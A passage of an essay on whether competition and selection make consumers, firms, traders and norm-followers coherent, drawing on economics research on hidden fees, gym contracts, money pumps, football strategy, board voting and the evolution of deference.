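The arrangement lasts as long as the $10 room discount is worth more to informed guests than the effort of avoiding the extras. The discount equals the naive share of guests times $20, so if avoiding the extras takes $5 worth of effort, more than 25% of guests must be naive. If only 20% were naive, a hotel would earn an average of $4 per guest by charging $20 for extras, but $5 by charging $5, which is low enough that nobody would bother to avoid them. Rooms would then cost $95, and every guest would pay $100 in total. Anything that makes avoidance easier for informed guests, as an AI shopping agent might, lowers the share of naive guests needed. If the effort were worth only $1, hotels could keep the scheme going with just over 5% of guests naive.

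Competition in this market is as strong as possible, and the hotels make no profit. Part of what the naive guests lose goes to the informed guests, who pay less than the room costs to supply. The rest is wasted, because the informed guests make an effort to avoid extras that cost nothing to provide.

Real buyers do overlook charges of this kind. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, a lecture by Laibson (2018), describes a better test, in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran 80 eBay auctions with different shipping charges. The average total price, including shipping, was $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14 when it cost $3.99. Bidders who took the shipping charge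 into account would have paid the same total either way.

### What the mistakes cost

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for up to nearly four years. At two of the clubs, people could pay monthly, usually $70 to $85, pay for a full year in advance at the price of ten months, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100. Members who paid the full monthly fee went 4.36 times a month on average in their first six months, so each visit cost them $17.27. Four in five would have paid less by buying passes. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 spent.

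A flat fee can be a sensible choice for someone who knows they are lazy, because going to the gym then never costs anything extra. But that person would know roughly how often they were going to go, and would cancel soon after giving up. The members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187 in fees. DellaVigna and Malmendier also interviewed 48 people at a shopping centre in California, who expected to visit their gyms 9.5 times in the next month. The New England members actually averaged 4.17 visits a month. The comparison is rough because these were different people in different places, but the gap is wide.

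Experience helped less than one might expect. Monthly members who stayed paid $22.56 a visit in the second half of their first year. Annual members did better because their contracts ended unless they renewed. On average they lost nothing compared with buying passes, and those who renewed went to the gym more often than the original group.

DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that gym members were overconfident, either about their self-control or about how easy it would be to fit exercise in. An expected-utility maximiser can hold false beliefs like these, so although the members lost money by a predictable mistake, this doesn't prove that they violated the axioms of expected utility.

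Some people's choices of health insurance are harder to defend. Suppose two plans cover the same treatment. One has a $1,000 deductible, meaning that the patient pays the first $1,000 of the year's bills. The other has a $500 deductible but costs $600 more a year. With the second plan, someone who stays healthy all year is $600 worse off, and someone who falls seriously ill is $100 worse off. The first plan is better however much treatment someone needs, so neither caution nor pessimism about their health is a reason to choose the second.

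Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), in *Choose to Lose*, studied 23,894 employees of an American firm where nearly every low-deductible plan was a bad deal of this sort. Most employees chose one of these plans, and they overspent by 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to choose one, and most people who had chosen badly did not switch the following year. People made similar choices in follow-up experiments with much shorter menus, so the number of options was not the main problem. Many people seem not to have understood how a deductible and a premium combine.

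The firm's situation is common. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that at roughly half of employers offering both kinds of plan, the high-deductible one is the better deal across a wide range of medical needs, typically saving over $500 a year. They also present evidence that this can happen without anyone intending it. Low-deductible plans have higher average costs, and an employer that simply passes the difference on to its staff can end up offering a dominated plan. Employees choose from the plans their employer offers, so a rival insurer cannot easily reach them with a better one. The health plans are therefore good evidence that costly mistakes last, but weaker evidence about the effects of competition.

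The same people may be making several such mistakes. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) connects choosing dominated health plans at a large public university with failing to claim the employer's contributions to retirement savings. This is in some tension with the Chinese supermarket study, in which consistency in an experiment did not predict consistency in the shop. Perhaps mistakes carry over more between similar tasks, such as two kinds of dull and confusing paperwork, than between an experiment and grocery shopping.

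The newest of these studies, *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025), examines ten popular American services using records from a large payment network. When a bank card expires or goes missing, its owner usually has to enter the new card's details for every subscription they want to keep, and so has to decide whether they still want it. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% each month around a card replacement.

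Einav and colleagues used two simple models to estimate how much extra revenue sellers earn when subscribers fail to cancel. The first assumes that subscribers aren't paying attention. It estimates that the average subscriber considers whether to keep a service in only 18% of months, which raises revenue by 87% on average compared with a world in which everyone reconsidered monthly. The increase ranges from 14% for one service to 230% for another. The second model assumes that people notice the charge but put off the nuisance of cancelling, and it estimates an average increase of 120%. In both models, making subscribers choose again every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

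These estimates are probably too high because they hold the price and the number of sign-ups fixed. In a field experiment with a European newspaper, fewer readers signed up when the subscription would renew automatically, so some people foresee their own inertia. Sellers who expect customers to forget may also compete for them with lower prices, as the hotels do. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the research, Avner Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but thinks that how bad this is depends on why they don't cancel.

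### Why money pumps are rarer than bad deals

No seller in these cases leads a customer round in a circle, as happened to the fruit trader. Competition seems to prevent that. Laibson's lecture begins with someone who wrongly believes that eating an apple will save their life. They would pay $10 million for one, but they pay the same price as everyone else because many farmers sell apples. If they believed that only one farmer's apples would work, that farmer could charge them nearly everything they had.

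Laibson then works through a money pump for a person who is biased towards the present. This person has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. They always give today full weight and each later day half weight, and each extra unit they eat in a day adds less than the one before. On the first day, they weight days two and three equally, so they would like to split the food for those days evenly. A trader with no competitors offers them 2.91 units today and 1.46 on each of the other days in exchange. They value this the same as what they have, and they accept.

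On the second day, the person gives that day twice as much weight as the third, so they no longer want an even split. The trader offers 1.84 units now and 0.92 tomorrow in return for the two portions of 1.46, and they accept again. They end up eating 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units over the three days, when they could have eaten 3, 2 and 1. The trader keeps about a third of a unit, which was possible only because the person didn't realise on the first day that they would change their mind on the second.

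When several traders compete, prices improve until the traders can no longer take anything from the person. The first trade swaps the 2 and the 1 for two portions of 1.5, and the second swaps them back, leaving the person where they began. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved more generally that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour.

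The proof assumes that a person's satisfaction adds up separately across periods, so what they ate yesterday doesn't change how much they enjoy today's food. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition that also protects a person whose tastes change. Trading must also be free. In an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has a cost, money pumps become plausible for people who misjudge their own future behaviour, as the gym members appear to have done.

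The protection is also narrower than it sounds. If the same person starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, they will trade at fair prices on both days and finish with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6 units, so nobody has pumped them, but judged by each day's weights, they are worse off on all three days than if they had never traded. The theorem doesn't help the hotel guests either, because competition drives prices towards cost where buyers respond to them, and naive guests respond only to the price of the room.

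Laibson and Yariv show that an absence of money pumps doesn't distinguish people with ordinary preferences from people without such preferences, so we can't infer from the rarity of money pumps that people are coherent. Their result also means that someone whose preferences would make them easy to exploit may never suffer the loss that was supposed to correct them.

### What happens when someone does run the pump

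Nobody traded against the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed, but other experimenters have exploited the same kind of contradiction. In Chu and Chu's *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), the experimenter ran the money pump on anyone whose prices for two bets contradicted their choice between them. After a few rounds, the reversals had almost disappeared.

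Markets can have a similar effect without anyone targeting a particular person. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had people trade bets in repeated auctions, and their prices became more consistent with their choices as the rounds went on. But part of the improvement depends on the task. They also found fewer reversals when people valued bets by choosing between things than when they named prices, with or without a market.

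In a study published in 2003, the economist John List ran Knetsch's swapping test for the endowment effect in a real market, a sports memorabilia show, using two collectors' items of similar value. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only 23% of ordinary visitors did. Visitors who traded often were as willing to swap as the dealers, while only 7% of the other visitors swapped. In 2004, List reported that experienced traders were just as willing to part with mugs and chocolate bars, so what they had learned was not confined to memorabilia.

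Experience probably explains part of why frequent traders show a weaker endowment effect, though people who are good at trading may also trade more. In later experiments, researchers gave some people trading practice and others none, and the practice weakened the effect. The Hadza seem to show the opposite pattern, since those who sold bows to tourists were less willing to swap than those in remote camps. Occasional trade with strangers may teach people to keep what they have, and it may take years of constant trade to learn when to give things up, though neither study tested this.

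These experiments are the best evidence that people can correct their own mistakes, and they also suggest that people seldom do so because they rarely get clear, repeated feedback. Chu and Chu's subjects lost money immediately, because of one mistake, and then faced the same situation again. List's dealers had made thousands of trades. In contrast, a gym member pays a fee that looks the same whether or not it is a mistake, and most people choose a health plan only once a year.

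### Buyers lose money, sellers lose the business

Biased consumers can keep making bad trades because they have incomes. A gym member who has wasted $614 gets paid again at the end of the month and can waste more. Even someone who goes bankrupt will need to buy food the next day. These facts are missing from one version of the traditional money-pump argument in economics, set out in Laibson's lecture, in which bad trades bankrupt people with odd preferences, who then cease to matter to the economy.

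Natural selection exerts even less pressure, since losing a few hundred dollars is unlikely to change how many children someone has. The Dutch study that linked consistent choices to 18% more household wealth suggests a larger loss, if inconsistency causes the gap. But poorer people don't reliably have fewer children, and mass-market subscriptions are far too recent for selection to have had much effect.

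Competition pushes sellers to exploit consumers' biases. An honest hotel that refuses to do so gets no guests, and it must either copy its rivals or close. Firms and investors make mistakes of their own, but a firm that gives up this revenue still has to match the prices of rivals that don't. Lenders already tailor their offers to the customer. According to Laibson's lecture, Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar found in 2018 that credit card companies sent less educated Americans offers with low introductory interest rates and high late fees.

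Consumers do learn, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer of these fees the longer they have had an account. They expect each trick to fade as people get used to it. But new customers keep arriving, older ones forget, and sellers think of new charges. A bank can also keep a profitable fee for decades, even as its managers change, while each customer has to learn about it separately.

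Coherent consumers also don't drive the others out of the market. An informed hotel guest pays $15 less than a naive one for the same stay, but this doesn't stop the naive guest from coming back. The informed guest would be $5 worse off if everybody learned to avoid the extras, because naive guests' spending on them keeps the room price down to $90.

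## Does competition make firms and traders more coherent than individuals?

A gym member who wastes money still gets paid next month, but a firm that keeps losing money eventually runs out. Competition should therefore put more pressure on firms, and on people who trade for a living, than on shoppers. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument for this in 1953. He wrote that businesses that did not behave roughly as if they were maximising profit would be unlikely to last, so economists may assume that firms maximise profit without asking how managers think. A firm that maximises expected profit is an expected-utility maximiser with profit as its utility, so if Friedman was right, firms should be more coherent than the people who run them.

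### What profit selects for

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made the weaker claim that a firm needs positive profits to survive, but not the largest possible ones. It only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is slow.

Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Before long, every car still moving is on that road. An observer might think the drivers had planned well, although they were just lucky. This kind of selection can make a population look sensible without making any individual more sensible, but it works only on what people happen to try, so if nobody had taken the road with petrol, every car would have stopped.

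Even a firm that maximises perfectly may not last. Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) describes a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm's owners want the highest expected dividends and value earlier dividends more than later ones. Their best policy is to keep reserves up to some ceiling and pay out the rest. Suppose the ceiling is $5 million and the firm loses $1 million in one year out of four. Five losing years in a row have a chance of about one in a thousand, but given enough time they will happen and bankrupt the firm. A rival that kept its earnings instead of paying them out would probably last longer but leave its owners worse off.

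### When traders with wrong beliefs lose their money

Financial markets look like the best place for selection to work, since a trader who is wrong loses money directly to one who is right. Suppose two traders bet with each other every day on whether it will rain, and the true chance of rain is 60%. Each day both stake everything they have, dividing it between rain and no rain according to the chances they believe in. The accurate trader puts 60% on rain, and the mistaken one puts 50%.

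Whatever the odds, each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, the accurate trader has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5 times as much money as the other. After a year with the same share of rain, the ratio is over 1,500.

Alvaro Sandroni proved a general result of this kind in 2000, and Blume and Easley extended it in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Traders who use their money in the way they judge best will, if their beliefs are wrong, buy too much of what pays off in futures that don't happen, and so have less money in the futures that do. In the long run, only the traders with the most accurate beliefs have any money left, regardless of how much risk they like to take.

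The result depends on three conditions listed in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010). Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade on every event that matters to them. Traders must be equally patient, and total consumption must stay within fixed limits.

A patient trader with wrong beliefs can easily end up richer than an accurate one who saves less. If the mistaken rain trader reinvests 98% of their money each day and the accurate one reinvests 95% and spends the rest, after the same 100 days the mistaken trader is three times as rich as the accurate one. When markets are incomplete, wrong beliefs can also change how much people save. If optimists bid up the price of an asset, accurate traders see that it is now a poor investment and spend more of their money instead. Because they save less, the optimists end up with the wealth. Tarek Coury and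 a co-author found that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of them wrong, however patient the traders are.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, show that traders with mistaken beliefs can outlast accurate ones even in complete markets. In their model, traders consume only once, at the end, and the economy can grow or shrink without limit. Most people are too cautious to invest in the way that would make their wealth grow fastest. An optimist with the same dislike of risk overestimates growth, and so invests more boldly and gets closer to the fastest growth. In one of the paper's numerical examples, output grows by about 12% a year on average, and the formulas imply that optimists outlast accurate traders as long as they overestimate that rate by less than 26 percentage points.

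These theorems are mostly about accuracy, not coherence. The trader who thought the chance of rain was 50% had consistent preferences and acted on them consistently. Someone who split their money 60/40 out of habit, without any beliefs about the weather, would have done as well as the accurate trader. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that some rational investment rules lose out to rules that no rational trader would adopt.

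### How long luck can last

People who take too much risk often earn more on average than people who take the right amount, because a few of them do extremely well. Suppose a gambler can bet any share of their money, at even odds, on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Betting 20% on heads each time makes their money grow fastest in the long run, a result John Kelly published in 1956. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, a gambler who bets 20% each time has 7.5 times their starting money, while one who bets 40% has lost 22% of theirs.

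But not everybody gets 60 heads. If both gamblers bet on the same coin, the reckless one is ahead of the careful one 38% of the time after ten tosses and 13% of the time after 100. If 1,000 reckless gamblers each bet on a separate coin, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them gets 74 or more heads in 100 tosses and ends up with over 110,000 times their starting money. A thousand careful gamblers would together have, on average, about 50,000 times one person's starting money. The richest gambler is therefore very likely to be reckless, and probably richer than all the careful gamblers combined.

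The lucky gambler's advantage fades, because 40% is too much to bet and their fortune will now tend to shrink. But a typical careful gambler would need about 425 more tosses to catch up, or more than four centuries if each toss stands for a year's investment decision.

Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to warn against treating survival as evidence of skill. In it, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A business that has lasted a century may be well run, but we can't tell from its age without knowing how many other businesses started.

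Accurate traders also tend to make the same bets, which exposes them to the shared bad luck that made hedging useful to animals. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) compares them to passengers choosing between a sound ferry and a leaky one. The sensible passengers all board the sound ferry, and on the rare day when it sinks they drown, while some careless passengers survive on the other. In the model, exactly one choice succeeds each time and nobody can stay ashore, so the sensible always die out eventually. Real investors can usually hold some cash, so the model shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

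### Do groups decide more coherently?

Firms also differ from individuals in that several people usually make the important decisions together. In 2012 Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher reviewed about 25 years of experiments in which groups and individuals played the same games for money. The groups fairly consistently played closer to what game theory predicts for rational, selfish players. In the bargaining game the two hunters played over their carcass, groups tended to offer less and accept less than individuals did.

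That is only partly evidence of coherence, since the proud hunter was coherent too, and a group that accepts a low offer may just care less about fairness. Groups have done less well on tests of the axioms themselves. In 1999 John Bone, John Hey and John Suckling gave pairs of people gambles in which the chances of winning were all reduced by the same proportion, and found the pairs no more consistent with expected utility theory than individuals.

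### Fourth down

The clearest test of Friedman's argument comes from American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it has failed after three, it usually kicks, either punting, which gives the opponent the ball far down the field, or trying for a field goal, which is worth three points. It can instead "go for it" and use the fourth down to try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent gets the ball on the spot.

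Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, chose this decision because competition should have perfected it. Head coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth lost or left their jobs each year. The choice comes up in every game, and everyone can see what other teams do. It affects a team's profits almost entirely through winning, so one can check directly whether teams choose what makes winning more likely.

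Romer used 11,112 situations from the first quarters of 732 National Football League games, played between 1998 and 2000, to estimate how many points each position on the field is worth. Take a team on fourth down two yards from scoring a touchdown. A field goal is nearly certain and brings three points, but the opponent then receives the ball in a position worth 0.6 points to them, so the kick is worth 2.4. A touchdown is worth about 6.4 on the same reckoning. If the attempt fails, the opponent starts from next to its own goal line, which is bad enough to be worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Attempts from there succeed about three times in seven, so going for it is worth:

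3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5 ≈ 3.6 points

The team should go for it if its chance of success is above 18%. Romer estimates that going for it raises the team's chance of winning the game by about three percentage points, which is a lot for one play. Teams were in this position nine times in the sample and kicked every time.

Across all field positions, Romer found 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. They almost never made the opposite mistake, going for it on only nine of the 1,604 fourth downs on which kicking was better. Teams went for it so rarely that Romer had to estimate their chances of success from third-down plays, which may differ a little. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) finds that many of the fourth-down recommendations professional analysts now make are too uncertain to be worth making, but that coaches are still too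 conservative after allowing for this.

NFL teams were slow to start going for it more often on fourth down. Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025) counts 463 attempts in the 1994 season, 456 in 2004 and 451 in 2014. Romer's paper had been on the internet since about 2002, and Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* reports that Bill Belichick, one of the league's most successful coaches, admitted to having read it. The number of attempts rose to 766 in 2024, 60% more per game than a decade earlier. Teams made a record 837 attempts in 2025 before the season had even ended, according to Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*. Smith's *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down even more* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Detroit Lions' coach went for it on his own 24-yard line late in a game.

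Some of the extra attempts come late in games, when a losing team has little choice, and Romer's estimates cover only the first quarter. Even so, teams in one of the most competitive labour markets in the world kept making a mistake that reduced their chances of winning for over a decade after an economist had worked out the answer and made it public. The league is also closed, so competition could remove coaches, but a team that played badly stayed in business. This makes the league a weaker test of Friedman's claim than an industry where losing firms close.

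Romer leaves open whether the coaches failed to maximise or were maximising something else. In a column quoted by Notre Dame Magazine, the writer Michael Lewis said that going for it might be excellent strategy but was "a risky career move". Fans and owners forgive a coach who punts and loses more readily than one who gambles and loses. On this account, every coach may have been coherent even though his team was losing games it could have won.

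### Shops and factories

Supermarkets, unlike teams in a football league, can go bankrupt through bad strategy. Yet DellaVigna, who studied the gym members, and Matthew Gentzkow reported in 2019 that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, although the customers and local competition differ widely. In the standard model of pricing, a shop whose customers buy 2% less for every 1% rise in price should charge twice the product's cost, and one whose customers buy 3% less should charge one and a half times the cost. A chain with both kinds of shop therefore makes less profit if it charges the same price in both. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million of profit a year.

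People in the industry most often explained the chains' uniform prices by managers' inertia and by worry about the brand. If chains expect customers to resent different prices, they may be earning more in the long run than the estimate allows for, which would make them more coherent than they look. Inertia would not justify uniform prices in this way.

The economist Chad Syverson compared American manufacturing plants within narrow industries and found that a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Such gaps tend to last for years. If competition removed firms that fell well short of the best, the worse plants would have closed or caught up.

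Some of the productivity gap between firms reflects better machines or workers that the data don't record, but some of it is bad management. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to a randomly chosen group of Indian textile plants and reported in 2013 that it raised their productivity by 17% in the first year. The advice mostly covered routine practices such as tracking stock and recording defects. The owners hadn't used these methods largely because they didn't know about them or didn't believe they would pay.

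### A board that votes in a circle

A firm can also be incoherent when everyone in it is coherent and wants the best for it. In an example from Bales, a company board has three directors, who decide by majority vote. Suppose they are choosing between three software suppliers, X, Y and Z:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
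| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a company's three directors choose between suppliers X, Y and Z by majority vote. Each director has transitive preferences, but Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle. The company starts with X, and each change of supplier costs $10,000, which the directors in favour think worth paying. Alice and Carol vote to replace X with Z, Bob and Carol vote to replace Z with Y, and Alice and Bob vote to replace Y with X. The company ends up with its original supplier and $30,000 less.

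Bales asks why companies put up with this, since their ruthless environment should have weeded it out. He infers that either the exploitability does little harm in practice or majority voting has benefits that outweigh it. He makes the same point about democracies, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z and the one after that Z to X. Bales takes this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt that developers' efforts to make AI more capable will also make it unexploitable.

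The first explanation is plausible. If three directors each rank three options at random, a cycle occurs in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18, and directors who all want the company to make money will agree more often than directors who rank at random. An outsider who wanted to run the money pump would have to know how each director ranked the options and be able to sell all three. Most boards also don't reopen a question right after settling it.

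That last habit prevents the pump but gives insiders a way to exploit the board. Suppose the board compares two suppliers, drops the loser, and then compares the winner with the third. If X and Y go first, X wins and then loses to Z. If Y and Z go first, Y wins and then loses to X. Whichever option the board leaves until last wins, so a chairman who knows the others' preferences can get his own first choice by arranging the order of the votes.

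The second explanation also has good support. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a few modest conditions and always produce a transitive result, unless it makes one person a dictator. A company could guarantee consistency by letting Alice decide everything, but it would lose what Bob and Carol know and their power to stop her. Companies compromise by leaving most decisions to one chief executive, the arrangement Grace compared a coherent agent to, and having the board vote on a few large ones.

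But Bales's inference is unsafe, because competition can only select among arrangements that firms have tried. If nearly every large company has a board that votes, as law and custom encourage, no rival with a better rule exists to outcompete them. On Alchian's account, the relatively best firms win even if they all share the same flaw.

### What helps firms and what holds them back

Firms do have advantages over the fruit trader in the first section, who never saw three preferences side by side. A company that paid to switch suppliers three times would have three invoices and an accountant to question them. It can also employ specialists who make the same kind of decision every day, like the memorabilia dealers who had lost most of the endowment effect. Accounts make it easy to spot a payment for nothing, which may be why firms seldom fall for anything like a money pump. They are much less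 help in spotting profit the firm never made, such as the supermarket's $16 million, because no invoice records it.

In financial markets, anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. This arbitrage can correct the price without correcting the person who got it wrong. Even in financial markets, arbitrage has limits. Kogan and colleagues give an example in which a trader with a negligible share of all wealth halves the price of the stock by spending that wealth mainly on claims that pay out when times are bad. Outside financial markets, arbitrage hardly works at all. Nobody can make money from a football team's bad punt except by playing against the team, and an investor who thinks a supermarket chain sets its prices badly has to buy enough of the company to change them.

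Firms probably keep such mistakes mainly because feedback is weak. Alchian thought that trial and error would rarely lead a firm to the best policy, because conditions usually change before managers can tell whether a trial succeeded. Suppose a football coach tried to learn from results alone whether going for it near the goal line raises the chance of winning by three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, he would need about 4,400 games in which he went for it and 4,400 in which he didn't, and a team plays 17 in a regular season. Romer could answer the question only by pooling every team's plays and valuing them in points.

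Alchian expected managers who can't learn from their own results to copy whoever seems to be succeeding, and to turn what they copy into convention. Fox Sports dates the change in football to 2017, when the Philadelphia Eagles won the championship with an aggressive style. One team's title is much weaker evidence than Romer's 11,112 situations, but it probably did more to change what coaches do, because owners and fans had less reason to blame a coach for trying what had worked for the champions.

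## Why do people keep norms of deference to authority?

The football coaches who copied the Philadelphia Eagles trusted a team that had succeeded. People take most of their beliefs on trust, and they also do much of what parents, bosses and officials tell them, sometimes to their own detriment. A young soldier who obeys an order to attack may die childless. This deference is the nearest human counterpart to corrigibility in an AI. It needs explaining, because natural selection should remove any disposition that, on balance, leaves people with fewer offspring.

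### Four reasons to stay away from a well

Suppose a villager hears that nobody may use the well. She might obey because a soldier will shoot anyone who comes near it. She might obey because a doctor says the water is poisoned, and she trusts the doctor's knowledge. She might obey because the mayor gave the order and she accepts that mayors may close wells, whatever she thinks of this decision. Or she might feel that disobeying is wrong in itself, and stay away even when nobody could see her.

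She behaves the same way in each case, but different things would make her stop. Her fear ends when the soldier goes home. Her trust in the doctor ends if the water proves clean, or if she learns to test it herself. Her respect for the mayor's office may end after a rigged election or an order to hand over her savings. If she has internalised a duty to obey, meaning that she follows it for its own sake, it doesn't depend on anyone being nearby. This duty is also the hardest to explain, because she goes thirsty even when she could safely cheat.

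Experiments on obedience often don't separate these reasons. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as being willing to meet a legitimate authority's demands even when they conflict with one's own values. That definition leaves out deference to the doctor, but it covers a villager who respects the mayor, one who fears him and one who believes he has a duty to obey.

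### The price of being teachable

Herbert Simon's *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) proposes that deference survives, even when it requires sacrifice, because it comes from a trait that also benefits people. Simon called this trait docility, in the old sense of being teachable. Docile people accept what others teach them, which gives them skills and other people's goodwill but also leads them to accept instructions to make sacrifices.

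In Simon's model, X is the number of children a person would have without any of this. Docility adds d children through skills and goodwill, and the sacrifices that society asks for take away c. Each docile person's sacrifices add b children to the population as a whole, and a fraction p of people are docile. The average numbers of children are:

docile people: X + d − c + bp

everyone else: X + bp

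Suppose people have 2 children on average before docility has any effect. Docility adds 0.5 children, and the sacrifices society asks of docile people take away 0.2. Those sacrifices also benefit everybody equally, adding 0.6 children per person if the whole population is docile and 0.3 if half of it is. With half the population docile, docile people have 2 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.6 children on average, and the others have 2.3. The gap is 0.3 however many people are docile, because both types get the same benefit from the sacrifices. If children take after their parents, docile people can go from 1% of the population to a majority in about 35 generations. But if the sacrifices took away 0.6 children, docile people would have 0.1 fewer children than the others and would slowly disappear. Simon compares the sacrifices to a tax, which society can levy only while it is smaller than the benefit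 of being docile.

The level of sacrifice at which docile people multiply fastest depends on how many people are docile. Suppose sacrifices have diminishing returns, so that a docile person who gives up c children of their own adds √c children to the population. If p is the fraction of people who are docile, the best c for docile people is p²/4. That is 0.01 children when a fifth of the population is docile and 0.25 when everyone is, so sacrifices that would be too large at first become sustainable as docility spreads.

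Simon thinks people mostly can't learn the skills and skip the sacrifices, though that would serve them better, because they can't tell which lessons are which. A child may learn not to eat the red berries, to wash before meals, to share meat and to come when the chief calls. She doesn't know enough to work out how each rule affects her own prospects, and testing the one about berries might kill her. Guilt and shame then make her keep even the rules she recognises as sacrifices. Simon accepts that docile people would lose some of their advantage if others could fake good behaviour without being found out.

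Simon's argument depends on society teaching people things that benefit them. *Simon's Selection Theory*, a review of the model, examines its assumption that social organisations know better than individuals. In a society that teaches useless medicine and disastrous wars, a docile person would gain little from docility (a low d) and lose a lot (a high c). Simon measured neither quantity. He meant the model to show that self-sacrifice could persist even if selection acted only on individuals' genes.

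### Rules that people enforce on themselves

Simon's docile people accept influence in general. Herbert Gintis's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003) turns this idea into a model of internalised norms, which people keep partly because breaking them brings guilt, shame or loss of self-respect. In the model, a gene gives people the ability to internalise norms, which lets society change what they want.

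Gintis argues that learning to care about a norm for its own sake can help people reproduce, even though someone who doesn't care about honesty can still act honestly whenever it helps. His reason is that people's inborn wants are only a rough guide to reproductive success, and human life changed too fast for genes to correct them. For example, someone who has learned to be ashamed of drunkenness may raise more children than someone who follows their appetites, drinks too much and neglects the harvest, even if neither was born wanting to be sober.

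Norms of self-sacrifice can then spread along with useful norms, which is the hitchhiking of the title. In his simulations, Gintis assumed that the useful norm raises fitness by 30% and that the ability to internalise norms lowers it by 5%. Suppose a norm of self-sacrifice lowers it by another 5%. A person with both norms then has a fitness of 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.17, relative to someone who can't internalise norms. A person with only the useful norm has a fitness of 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.24. That difference alone would tend to eliminate the sacrificing norm.

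A norm of deference can survive even if it lowers its holders' fitness, as long as society keeps teaching it. Suppose nearly everyone has the norm, it lowers fitness by a fraction s, and neighbours, rituals and schools convert a fraction γ of the young people who did not get it from their parents. In each generation, the share of people without the norm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s) because of their higher fitness, then shrinks by the fraction γ because of teaching. The norm is stable if s is less than γ. With s at 0.05 and γ at 0.3, the share of people without it is multiplied by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, so it shrinks by about a quarter each generation.

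Gintis also let people copy those who were doing better than themselves. The sacrificing norm then lasts only if the strength of this copying, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below (γ − s)/(1 − γ), which is 0.36 here. Weaker copying is enough to end a norm that demands more sacrifice. Gintis gives this as a reason why no society has lasted long on the principle that people should contribute according to ability and take according to need. Simon similarly observed that China and the Soviet Union tried to create a "new man" but ended up with people who still cared mostly about themselves and their families.

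The model is less good at explaining how internalisation began. A lone carrier of the gene usually marries someone without the norm, and only half of their children who inherit the gene also pick up the norm. With Gintis's numbers, the gene can't spread when it is rare unless something else helps, such as people tending to marry others like themselves.

Later models give more weight to punishment. In Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson's *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), simulated individuals choose whether to join in group efforts and whether to punish those who don't. Internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily where groups encouraged members to punish shirkers. Encouraging only participation was not effective. Most individuals became moderately attached to the norms, but in some runs a few would make extreme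 sacrifices whatever the cost, and a few were unaffected by norms. Kido and Takezawa also found, in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, that norms which put punishment ahead of cooperation prompt internalisation.

People who have internalised a duty to obey can still be coherent, because on Gintis's account the duty changes what they maximise. If deference has survived because deferential people did well, its survival is little evidence about whether selection was too weak to make people coherent.

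### Competition between groups

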